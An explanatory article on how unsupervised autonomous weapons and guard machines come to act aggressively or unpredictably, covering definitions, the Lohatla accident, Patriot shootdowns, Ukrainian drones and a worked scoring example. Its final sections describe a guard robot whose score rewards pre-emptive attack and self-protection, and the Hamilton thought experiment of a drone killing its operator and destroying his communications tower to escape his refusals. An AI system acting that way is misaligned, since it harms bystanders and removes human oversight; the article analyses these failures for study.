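# Unpredictable or aggressive behaviour of unsupervised autonomous systems

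## What these machines are and what "aggressive" and "unpredictable" mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, once started, chooses its own actions from what it senses, without a person approving each one. Examples include air-defence guns, hunting drones, driverless cars, spacecraft and some software agents. People worry mainly that such a system may harm someone its operators never meant to harm, and that the operators may be unable to predict what it will do. Both worries grow when the system works far from people or faster than they can follow.

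Unsupervised autonomous systems range from sentry guns to space probes. Mind Hacks' *To the bunkers! No really, to the bunkers* (2007) described a robot sentry that Samsung developed with a South Korean university for the border with North Korea. It exchanges passwords with approaching soldiers through a microphone and speakers, and if a password fails, it can sound an alarm or open fire with rubber bullets or a machine gun. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach a probe orbiting Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so if an engineer responds as soon as a fault appears on the screen, the command reaches the probe 6 to 44 minutes after the fault occurred. The probe is unarmed, and the sentry's operators may be within walking distance of it, but nobody can correct either machine in time. If the sentry fires without approval, the burst is over before an officer can object,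 and the probe completes a manoeuvre before anyone on Earth knows that it began.

### Autonomy and supervision

Supervision here means that a person can see what the machine is doing and can stop or correct it in time to make a difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, gives the usual military names for three degrees of supervision. With a human "in the loop", the machine engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can interrupt it.

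*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, calls a weapon autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. A homing missile counts as "semi-autonomous" if an operator chose the particular aircraft or formation of tanks before launch. A missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model counts as autonomous, because it selects the individual target itself.

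The Red Cross definition is close to the American one and explains how the weapon is triggered. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a target profile, a general description such as a heat shape, a radar signature, or a speed and direction.

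Autonomous weapons don't require machine learning, and the ICRC notes that they "may, but need not" rely on artificial intelligence. Under the ICRC's definition, a landmine qualifies because its pressure plate is a sensor and its target profile is a weight. So do the close-in guns that militaries have used for years to shoot down missiles in their last seconds of flight. The American directive expressly excludes mines. The Congressional Research Service points out that the American categories are based on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication.

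The American wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the new text to cover the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones because, it argues, the choice to strike will increasingly be made in that software.

According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons are supervised in real time by a human operator who can intervene, and most operate only where no civilians are present. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as operator-supervised only if its design lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a weapon whose stop button works too slowly does not qualify. But *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study that catalogued 28 air-defence systems, argues that military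 practice has come to treat a reduced role for the operator as normal and appropriate.

### Aggression as conduct

Aggression in a machine is harm or force against others that the operators did not intend or that the situation did not require. The word does not imply anger or a wish to dominate, as it would for a person. The nearest official term is "unintended engagement", which the US Department of Defense defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Aggression is broader, and also covers a driverless car that forces its way through a crossing or a robot sentry that shoots an intruder whom a shouted warning would have turned back.

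Suppose a farmer walks towards a sentry gun at dusk with a hoe over his shoulder, and the gun kills him. At least four things could explain the killing.

- Mistaken recognition: the software matched the hoe to its profile of a rifle.
- A badly chosen objective: the software recognised a farmer, but its designers had given it credit only for crossings prevented, and a bullet prevents a crossing more surely than a warning does.
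- A reaction to another machine: a sentry on the far side swung round when this one moved, and this one answered the swing with fire.
- A mechanical or software fault: a relay stuck, a part broke, or an error in the code sent a firing command that the targeting logic had never issued.

All four cases look the same to a witness, but their repairs have almost nothing in common. More training images may stop a gun from mistaking hoes for rifles, but they won't fix a stuck relay. If the gun has the wrong objective, perfect recognition makes it more efficient at killing farmers.

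Official definitions can blur the difference between a malfunction and a bad objective. The US Department of Defense defines "failure" as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform "as intended or designed", and lists causes including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The list is sensible, but a bad objective doesn't fit easily into it. A machine that does exactly what its designers specified has failed under this definition only if one reads "intended" separately from "designed".

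### The Lohatla accident

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured fifteen at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Investigators attributed the accident to a broken part, but it became famous as the case of a robot that ran amok.

In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, South Africa's defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota (2007), told parliament how the accident happened. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets up to two kilometres away. The guns have an electric mode, in which a computer keeps the barrels within safety boundaries, and a manual mode, in which the crew sights the gun on its target and clamps the barrel in place. The crews had set the guns to manual that day. The gun on the far right had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the others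 went on firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots down the line of guns.

Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), published the day after the accident, gave a different account, in which a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. Later figures for the length of the burst also disagree. Lekota's published statement puts it at under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted him as saying an eighth of a second, which is hard to believe because a single barrel would have to fire at least 7,200 rounds a minute. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds.

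The idea that the gun was a robot came from the press. ITWeb, a South African technology site, reported that the army was investigating a possible software glitch, although the army's spokesman said in the same article that he assumed the problem was mechanical. A Wired blog, which Boing Boing (2007) quoted, then placed the gun among machines that "start firing mysteriously on their own". Gizmodo's headline, which Lemonodor (2007) preserved, was "Robot Cannon Goes Berserk, Kills 9", and Time wrote of robotic cannons that could acquire targets and reload themselves. Within a week, reports were treating what the gun could do in some configurations as what it did that morning. Jim O'Halloran, a specialist at *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence*, objected at the time. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suspected a jammed shell and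 called it "not a robot gone out of control".

The board of inquiry agreed with him that the cause was mechanical but identified a different part. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the board found a break in the interface between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on such a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the police investigation also found a mechanical error, and found no negligence or software glitch. A broken traverse explains why the gun turned, and the shots need no separate explanation if, as the minister said, the crew had already resumed firing.

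These findings call for some caution. The public learned them from the minister's announcement. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) described an opposition party pressing for the full text, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* shows the opposition still asking under a later minister. Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during upgrade trials in the 1990s, and he suspected the software. After the findings came out, he told Engelbrecht that there had surely been negligence, because his information suggested that nobody had fitted end-stops, the blocks that keep a gun within a safe arc and cut its power at the edge. A mechanical fault is still the best-supported explanation, because the sheared pins in ten guns are physical evidence and the minister had described the manual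 setting months before the board reported.

If that explanation is right, the gun did not select any targets and was not working as an autonomous system. Scholars still use the incident as a warning about such systems. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* concludes that, "regardless of the cause", anyone can become a target, even the people meant to control the weapon. But what would have prevented the deaths depends on the cause. A ban on machines that select their own targets would not have saved the nine soldiers, though an end-stop might have.

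### Three senses of unpredictability

Unpredictability is the operators' inability to say in advance what the machine will do. They can be in that position for quite different reasons.

A machine may be called unpredictable because it is unreliable, behaving differently under the same conditions, or because its reasoning is opaque. A gun with a half-sheared pin is unreliable, though any mechanic can understand it. An image classifier with millions of learned parameters can be right 999 times in 1,000, yet its operators may be unable to explain why or tell which image it will get wrong. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes predictability (the system does what people expect) from understandability (it does so for reasons people can understand). *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025)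 likewise lists lack of transparency and operational unreliability as separate risks.

The remaining source of unpredictability is the machine's surroundings. A landmine is about as reliable and transparent as a weapon can be, but the soldier who lays it does not know whether a tank or a school bus will set it off. The ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons in general cannot determine beforehand who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where, because its surroundings trigger it. Limiting the area or duration of operation reduces this uncertainty, but maintenance and testing do not remove it.

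In practice the three overlap. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems cannot always perform as well in the field as they did in testing, and that they are liable to failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Operators can know that errors will occur, and perhaps roughly how many, but not which encounters will produce them.

A system can be unpredictable without being aggressive, or aggressive without being unpredictable. A drone that crashes at random may hurt nobody. A sentry gun programmed to shoot everything that moves is aggressive, but its behaviour is easy to predict.

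### What removing supervision changes

Taking the supervisor away need not make the machine err more often. It lets the errors accumulate. Let λ be the number of encounters per hour, *p* the probability that the machine acts wrongly in an encounter, and *T* the hours until someone stops it. The expected number of wrongful acts is then

$$E = \lambda \times p \times T$$

up to a ceiling that the machine's ammunition or reach imposes. For a sentry with 10 encounters an hour and a 1% chance of error in each, and with errors independent of one another, the figures are these:

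| Time until someone stops the machine | Expected wrongful acts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.002 | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.1 | 10% |
| 8 hours | 0.8 | 55% |
| 48 hours | 4.8 | 99% |

The sentries in the top and bottom rows are the same machine, with the same sensors and error rate. Time is measured from when that error rate sets in, for instance when fog arrives or a sensor fails. If the supervisor notices only because the machine has already shot someone, that victim is in addition to the 0.002.

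The ceiling can matter more than the clock. With ammunition for only three engagements, the 48-hour figure drops from 4.8 to 2.8 at most. (It falls below three because in some runs the machine makes fewer than three mistakes.)

The same average can also describe harm that is spread very unevenly. Suppose "1%" means that one sentry in a hundred has a defect that makes it misread everybody. The expected number of wrong actions over 48 hours is still 4.8 per sentry, but 99 sentries harm no one and the hundredth acts wrongly 480 times, or until it runs out of ammunition. Machines from one production line tend to share defects, as the ten guns with sheared pins did.

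The same calculation applies to human guards, and the result can favour the machine. According to a US government white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, automated target identification can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. If a machine errs in 0.1% of encounters and a lone human guard in 1%, then over 48 hours the machine commits about 0.5 wrongful acts and the guard 4.8. But if a sergeant beside the guard steps in within a minute, the guard's figure falls to 0.002, far below the unsupervised machine's 0.5.

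People standing near a machine are not always supervising it. The gun at Lohatla had a crew of four, but its burst lasted no more than two seconds according to every later account.

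## How a guarding machine decides that something is a threat

The error probability *p* in the calculation above has several sources. A guarding machine senses something, tracks it, compares it with a target profile, perhaps challenges it, and then fires or holds fire. A mistake at any step can lead to a wrongful shot, although later steps catch some mistakes.

### From sensor reading to shot

Sensors register only a few properties of an object. A thermal camera shows a person at night as a warm upright shape, whether they are wearing a uniform or civilian clothes. A radar measures distance, direction and speed. The Israeli Harpy and Harop drones detect the radio emissions of air-defence radars and crash into the source. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes these drones as possibly the first offensive autonomous weapons.

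Tracking software then joins successive readings into a track, a running estimate of where one object is and where it is heading. When two people cross paths behind a bush, the software may swap their tracks. If only one of them has given the password, the machine then treats that person as unidentified and the other as cleared. Every later step relies on the tracks, so the swap is hard to notice.

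Next the machine compares the track with its target profile. The profile may be a written rule, such as "faster than 300 metres a second, descending, and heading for the ship", or a classifier, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled images to give each new image a score. The designers choose the score above which an image counts as a match. If they lower it, the machine misses fewer attackers but mistakes more harmless people, such as farmers, for attackers. Raising it has the opposite effect. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better sensor or a better classifier.

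A match with some profiles is much stronger evidence than a match with others. Very little except an air-defence radar emits like one, so the Harpy's profile is narrow, though it doesn't show who is standing beside the antenna. Image categories are looser. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of what a drone's software can learn to recognise. None of these categories means "enemy". To get from "person" to "enemy", the designers must add something that isn't in the image, usually the person's location.

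Profiles also work badly outside the conditions their designers had in mind. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this brittleness. An autonomous system does exactly what its program specifies and cannot depart from its instructions when they no longer suit the situation. It may outperform people in ordinary situations but, in an unusual one, make a mistake that no person would have made.

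A challenge is the only step at which the approaching person or aircraft can give the machine more information. The machine may ask for a password, play a recorded warning or send an electronic query to an aircraft's transponder. A correct answer is good evidence that the visitor is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of hostility, because a friendly visitor may be deaf, not understand the language or have a broken transponder.

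The faster an object is moving, the less of this sequence a machine has time to go through. TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports that the Phalanx, one of the close-in anti-missile guns mentioned earlier, can detect an object at 10 miles, identify it as an attack at 5 miles and destroy it at 2 miles. A missile cannot respond to a challenge, and at 600 miles an hour it covers the three miles between identification and destruction in 18 seconds. At 1,500 miles an hour it covers them in about 7 seconds. An officer can hardly do more in that time than press a stop button.

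The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun made by the South Korean defence contractor DoDAAM, can detect and fire at people up to 3 kilometres away, according to IEEE Spectrum. An intruder walking at 5 kilometres an hour would take 36 minutes to cover that distance. The shortage of time that justifies automatic fire against missiles is therefore a poor reason to fire automatically at people on foot. It is a better reason if the intruder has a rifle and is already within range of the guard post, or if the communication link to the operator has failed.

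### The Korean sentry guns

The Samsung robot with the password challenge, described earlier, is called the SGR-A1. GlobalSecurity.org, a defence reference site, reports that it treats anyone who enters its part of the demilitarised zone as an enemy, since nobody may enter without permission. This makes recognition much easier because the software has to distinguish people from animals such as deer, but not soldiers from farmers.

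The presumption that anyone in the zone is an enemy can be wrong. A North Korean soldier who wants to defect, a lost villager and a South Korean patrol that took a wrong turn all match the profile. The password protects only the patrol, and only if one of its members remembers it. If the gun shoots the defector, its software may have worked perfectly, because the error is in the rule that treats any person in the zone as an enemy.

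Accounts differ on whether the SGR-A1 can fire by itself. Jean Kumagai (2007), in *A Robotic Sentry for Korea's Demilitarized Zone*, quoted a Samsung engineer who said that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but she also reported that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the robots could keep watch automatically but could not fire automatically. The two accounts may both be right if Samsung had since removed the mode, or had locked it in the guns that the army received. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a gun has a working automatic mode, because the two versions may differ only in their software.

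DoDAAM, which makes the Super aEgis II, has been more open about the same choice. It told Simon Parkin (2015), for the BBC's *Killer robots: The soldiers that never sleep*, that the original version could fire automatically and that its customers all asked for safeguards because they feared the gun might make a mistake. An operator now has to enter a password to unlock the gun and then approve the shot. This account comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in presenting the gun as both capable and safe. Still, by this account, the customers did not trust the gun to work unaided, even though they were paying for an automatic one and had every reason to want it to.

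### Why most identifications can be wrong

The buyers' caution makes sense even if the gun is very accurate. Suppose that in one year 100,000 harmless people and 10 hostile ones approach a guarded stretch of border. The gun's software correctly identifies 99% of the hostile people, and it wrongly identifies 0.1% of the harmless ones as hostile. It then makes 9.9 right identifications on average and 100 wrong ones. The probability that a person whom the gun has identified as hostile really is hostile is

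$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{identified as hostile})=\frac{0.99\times 10}{0.99\times 10+0.001\times 100{,}000}=\frac{9.9}{109.9}\approx 9\%$$

About 91% of the people the software identifies as hostile are harmless, although it is right about 999 of every 1,000 harmless people. This is because harmless people outnumber hostile ones by 10,000 to one, so the one in 1,000 it gets wrong still outnumber all the attackers. Statisticians use the term *base rate* for the share of hostile people among all those who approach, and people who hear only the accuracy figures tend to forget it.

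The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Wrong identifications a year | Right identifications a year | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9.9 | 91% |
| The gun detects every attacker | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| A challenge clears 90% of the harmless people identified | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |
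| A fence keeps out all but 100 harmless people | 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |

Better detection helps little compared with keeping harmless people out of the area. A fence that keeps farmers away does as much good as a thousandfold improvement in the software, and it is much easier to check that a fence works than to show by testing that a false-alarm rate is one in a million. The Korean presumption is sound in this respect, because a gun with fairly crude detection makes few mistakes in a strip where almost nobody harmless walks. If the same gun guards a road to a market, nearly everyone it identifies as a threat is a harmless shopper.

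A second check would help greatly if its errors were independent of the first check's. Two independent checks with the same error rates would leave 0.1 wrong identifications a year and 9.8 right ones. But a second camera of the same type, running the same software from nearly the same angle, will probably mistake the same hoe for a rifle. The second check has to use different information, such as a voice, a transponder or a call to the village to ask who is in the fields.

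This also applies when a human confirms each shot. With 110 identifications a year, the operator of the imaginary gun gets one about every three days, and ten out of eleven are false. An operator with a good camera and a few minutes can reject most of the false ones, but one who sees only a red square marked "hostile" on a screen has no information to check the identification against.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

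American Patriot batteries faced a similar imbalance during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reported about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot batteries. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. If each flight counts as one encounter, the error rate was about 0.005%, one-twentieth of the imaginary sentry gun's. But two of the batteries' eleven engagements, or 18%, were against their own side.

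A Patriot missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado bomber on March 23 as the aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were based on the many such missiles worldwide. The board considered the criteria too broad and thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq.

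The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as a missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched in self-defence. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on false alarms. The board thought a crew with a better picture would probably have held fire for longer.

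A person therefore made the final decision in the Tornado case. Scharre argues that a human who authorises each engagement is a natural fail-safe, because that person can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. The Tornado's crew still died, because the operators had only the symbol and the missing reply to go by.

On April 2, a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system identified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, the launchers were on standby and could not fire, but the system was in automatic mode. When an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement, the computer launched missiles at the track.

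In a paper on autonomous weapons, CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, lists the F/A-18 case as an example of fallible human judgment. It could equally be listed as machine error, because the machine made the classification. The choice of category matters because it affects which remedy is considered. A rule against automatic fire would probably have saved the Navy pilot, but it would not have helped the Tornado crew, who needed tighter missile criteria, a working transponder or a battery with a view of the air traffic.

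The Defense Science Board found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly and that Patriot batteries and other air-defence units shared too little information. It also criticised the Patriot's operating procedures, which were largely automatic and taught crews to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for, in which most fast objects in the sky would be hostile, but in Iraq nearly all of them were friendly. The board recommended better identification, better communications and procedures that give operators more control over the system's major actions.

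### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could question the crews and examine the equipment. The evidence is weaker for the newest cases, in which drones in Ukraine reportedly chose their own targets. Most of it comes from one side in the war or from a drone maker.

On July 6, 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* describes the attack, drawing on a New York Times investigation. The operators had chosen the station but had no radio link to the drones after launch. Near the station, the software on one drone selected what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and hit a block of flats instead. People had taken cover beside the wall, and the blast killed three of them: a student of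 19 and two men, aged 41 and 48.

Both armies have used image-recognition software in drones for years, but usually only for steering. A pilot picks out a particular vehicle, and the software guides the drone during the last seconds, when jamming may have cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Under the American directive quoted earlier, such a drone is only semi-autonomous. At Zaporizhzhia the operators chose only a place and a category of object, and left the rest to the software. As Hindustan Times points out, drones of both kinds may have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software and in whether a person made the final choice.

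The strongest physical evidence concerns the hardware. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed a small Nvidia computer inside each. According to Kramer, Nvidia confirmed what it was. The computer is a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars, and a drone can use the same model to steer itself over the last stretch to a target, so finding one does not show whether a person or the drone chose the target.

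The missing antennas also suggest autonomous targeting, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that they would not prove it by themselves, since a drone without an antenna might follow a programmed route to fixed coordinates. The software is the best evidence of target selection. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so their specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed which objects it had learned to attack, including propane tanks. If this is right, the drone had a target profile and did more than fly to fixed coordinates.

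Ukrainian officials and specialists interpreted the code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) observes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. About six drones took part in the attack, so the code may have come from a different drone than the one that exploded by the wall. It seems well supported that the Russians were testing drones of this type over the city, but the claim that this particular drone selected a propane tank in its last seconds is an inference from the wreckage and from what similar drones carried. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

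If the published accounts are correct, the drone was searching for propane tanks when it hit a wall and killed the three people. Nothing in those accounts suggests that the software mistook them for a target. A piloted drone that hit the same wall would also have killed them, although a pilot might have seen them and turned away. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, asks who intended the deaths, given that the operators had selected "a target category, not a victim". But the operators sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had repeatedly aimed these test drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at recruitment centres. Much of the danger to civilians came from the choice of target, and a more accurate drone would have set off a propane tank.

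The evidence for the earlier Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts a June 2026 report of a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten drones reportedly cut their communications link, used onboard software to search for targets and attacked without further human input. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says at least two combatants were killed. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially says it fields no such weapons.

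These accounts include no wreckage, code or video to support the claim. Small Wars Journal, writing about such weapons in general, says that drones that cut their link and then blow up leave little to examine. A manufacturer benefits from being known for making the first drone that fought alone, but he also takes a risk by admitting to something his government officially disowns. The test may well have happened as he describes it, but the account comes from one person with an interest in the claim, two years after the event.

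He said of the area selected for the attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If his description is accurate, the operators relied on the area to make the targets legitimate, much as the Korean presumption does, and the software only had to find people or vehicles in it. A front line contains few farmers, but it does contain wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are protected by the laws of war and also match a profile for "person". Ukraine has continued to experiment. According to Meduza, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that its forces were testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. No reports of deaths from those tests had appeared by August 2026.

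### How often people make the same mistake

People also misidentify targets, sometimes despite correct data from their equipment. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Sailors in the ship's control room had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, but the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar data and directs the weapons, had recorded it climbing.

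In his 1988 investigation for the US military, Rear Admiral William Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the crew's error. Fogarty added that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

An automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The aircraft had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used, was flying towards a warship that was fighting Iranian gunboats, and did not answer the ship's warnings. A broad enough threat profile would have matched it, just as the missile criteria matched the Tornado. But the case does show that a machine can avoid one important source of human error, because people who expect an attack can see a falling altitude that is not in the data.

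The Vincennes was one of many cases of misidentification. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to such mistakes. Soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant after a firefight. A helicopter crew targeted a convoy carrying women and children because it thought it was preventing an attack. Friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. At a United Nations meeting in 2017, one participant worried that an autonomous weapon would not notice that an apparent combatant was mentally ill. CNA replied that experience in Afghanistan gives no reason to assume that a soldier would notice either.

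Kramer reports that some experts even argue that weapons should carry recognition software, because unguided bombs and artillery shells can't detect what is below them. This is a strong argument when the alternative is an unguided weapon. If the alternative is a pilot watching a video feed, the software has to do better than the pilot, and very little published evidence compares the two.

CNA's figure of "about half" is a share of casualties, so it does not show how often soldiers misidentify civilians. It would be the same if they misidentified one civilian in a hundred or one in a million. TribLive reports that the land-based Phalanx in Iraq stopped 177 incoming attacks with no reported mishaps. That is a good record, but it does not include how many friendly helicopters and other harmless objects came within the gun's reach and were correctly left alone. Makers of drone software prefer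 to publish hit rates. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, claims that its module makes hits two to five times as frequent, Hindustan Times reports. A higher hit rate means that more drones reach the object they are aimed at, whether or not it is the right one.

CNA asks states to compare the rates of inadvertent engagements for autonomous weapons and for other weapons. To do that fairly, they would need to record at least the following:

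- How many harmless people, vehicles or aircraft the soldier or machine encountered, including all those that came to no harm.
- The conditions of each encounter, such as light, distance, warning time and the number of civilians nearby, so that a gun over open water does not compete with an infantryman in a village.
- How many real attackers each of them missed, since a gun that never fires has a perfect record with civilians.
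- Who the dead and injured were, as established by somebody other than the operator or the manufacturer.
- How the errors cluster, because identical machines share their defects and soldiers rarely do.

No army publishes such a record, and the encounters without casualties are the hardest part to reconstruct because nobody writes reports about them. A machine could log them automatically, which would be an advantage over human guards if the machine survives and its owner lets others read the log.

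If the comparison favoured the machine, CNA suggests, its use might count as a "feasible precaution" under the laws of war, which require attackers to take such precautions to spare civilians. CNA also warns against judging a machine only by whether it follows the rules. It cites an early study in which driverless cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash, although they were never at fault. They obeyed the traffic rules but did not anticipate bad human drivers. (That study predates today's driverless cars, so its figure is no guide to how safe they are.)

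How well soldiers judge threats also depends on their training and procedures. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan made more of its decisions during planning. Before an operation, analysts watched an area to learn what normal civilian life looked like there, so that soldiers had fewer judgments to make under fire. CNA found that civilian casualties fell with no apparent harm to the missions. A machine that judges threats better than a hurried soldier might still do worse than a soldier prepared in this way.

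Users of autonomous weapons also make decisions earlier, because they set the target profile and the area before launch. A soldier in Afghanistan could still see the convoy and hold fire, but the operators at Zaporizhzhia had no link to let them learn that people were sheltering beside the wall.

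## How the objective can make attack the best choice

A machine that recognises everybody correctly can still attack someone it should have left alone, because its objective may rank attack above every other action. The objective is the goal or quantity the designers want the machine's choices to advance, and in software it is often a running score. A planning program predicts which action will lead to the highest score, and a learning program finds such actions by trial and error, so anything the score leaves out has no effect on the choice.

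### A guard robot with a simple score

Suppose a guard robot loses 1 point for each minute that an intruder spends inside a fence. If the robot warns an intruder, he takes ten minutes to leave, and it loses 10 points. If it disables him as he enters, which takes one minute, it loses 1 point. If it attacks him before he crosses the line, it loses no points, so pre-emptive attack gets the best score. Because the score penalises time but not injury, the robot does best by attacking everyone who might conceivably enter rather than risking points by waiting, even though the designers wrote nothing hostile into the score.

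The obvious fix is a penalty of *H* points for harming a person. Warning then scores better than attacking if *H* is more than 10. But some intruders fight back. Suppose a warned intruder has a 5% chance of disabling the robot, and other intruders then spend 1,000 minutes inside before anyone replaces it. That risk adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 points to the expected loss from a warning.

| Action | Points lost, time only | With a penalty for harm | With a 5% risk to the robot as well |
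|---|---|---|---|
| Warn after entry | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Disable on entry | 1 | 1 + *H* | 1 + *H* |
| Attack before entry | 0 | *H* | *H* |

The penalty must now exceed 60. In general, warning wins only if

$$H > w + qL$$

where *w* is the cost of a warning, *q* the probability that the warned intruder disables the robot, and *L* the number of points lost afterwards. Nobody programmed the robot to protect itself. The term *qL* is there because a disabled robot keeps no one out.

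Testing can easily miss this. If the designers set *H* at 30 and test the robot on unarmed volunteers, it warns every one of them. In the field, it attacks as soon as its estimate of *q* rises above 2%.

*L* depends largely on how far away the people are. If a technician can replace the robot within an hour, *L* is at most 60 and the penalty has to exceed 13. If the replacement takes a week and someone is inside the whole time, the penalty has to exceed 514. Removing supervision therefore not only lets errors accumulate, as described in the first section, but also changes which action scores best, even with the same robot and intruder.

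The penalty needed also depends on how far ahead the robot plans. If it values each minute 1% less than the one before, the next 1,000 minutes are worth about 100 points instead of 1,000, and a penalty of about 15 is enough. The designers could also stop the count whenever the robot is out of action, but it would then score best by letting the first intruder smash it, since being disabled would spare it all further losses. Because such a guard is useless, designers will keep the count running or award points for quiet minutes, and either choice again gives the robot a reason to protect itself.

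Setting *H* at a million still leaves two problems. The penalty works only for injuries that the robot detects, so if its sensors miss half of them, *H* has to be twice as large to have the same effect. A huge penalty can also keep the robot from giving useful warnings. If one siren in 10,000 makes somebody stumble and get hurt, a million-point penalty raises the expected loss from a warning by 100 points, to 160. Ignoring an intruder who would leave by himself after two hours loses only 120, so the robot would ignore him. Designers can instead forbid certain actions regardless of their score; a later section covers such limits.

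### The drone that killed its operator in a thought experiment

A well-known story about a US Air Force drone follows the same logic. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of the service's AI testing, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his story, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had the final say. When the operator refused a strike, the drone killed him. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communications tower that carried his refusals.

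News outlets reported this as a simulation the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied running it, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. No drone killed anyone, even in a simulation, so the story is not evidence of how drones behave.

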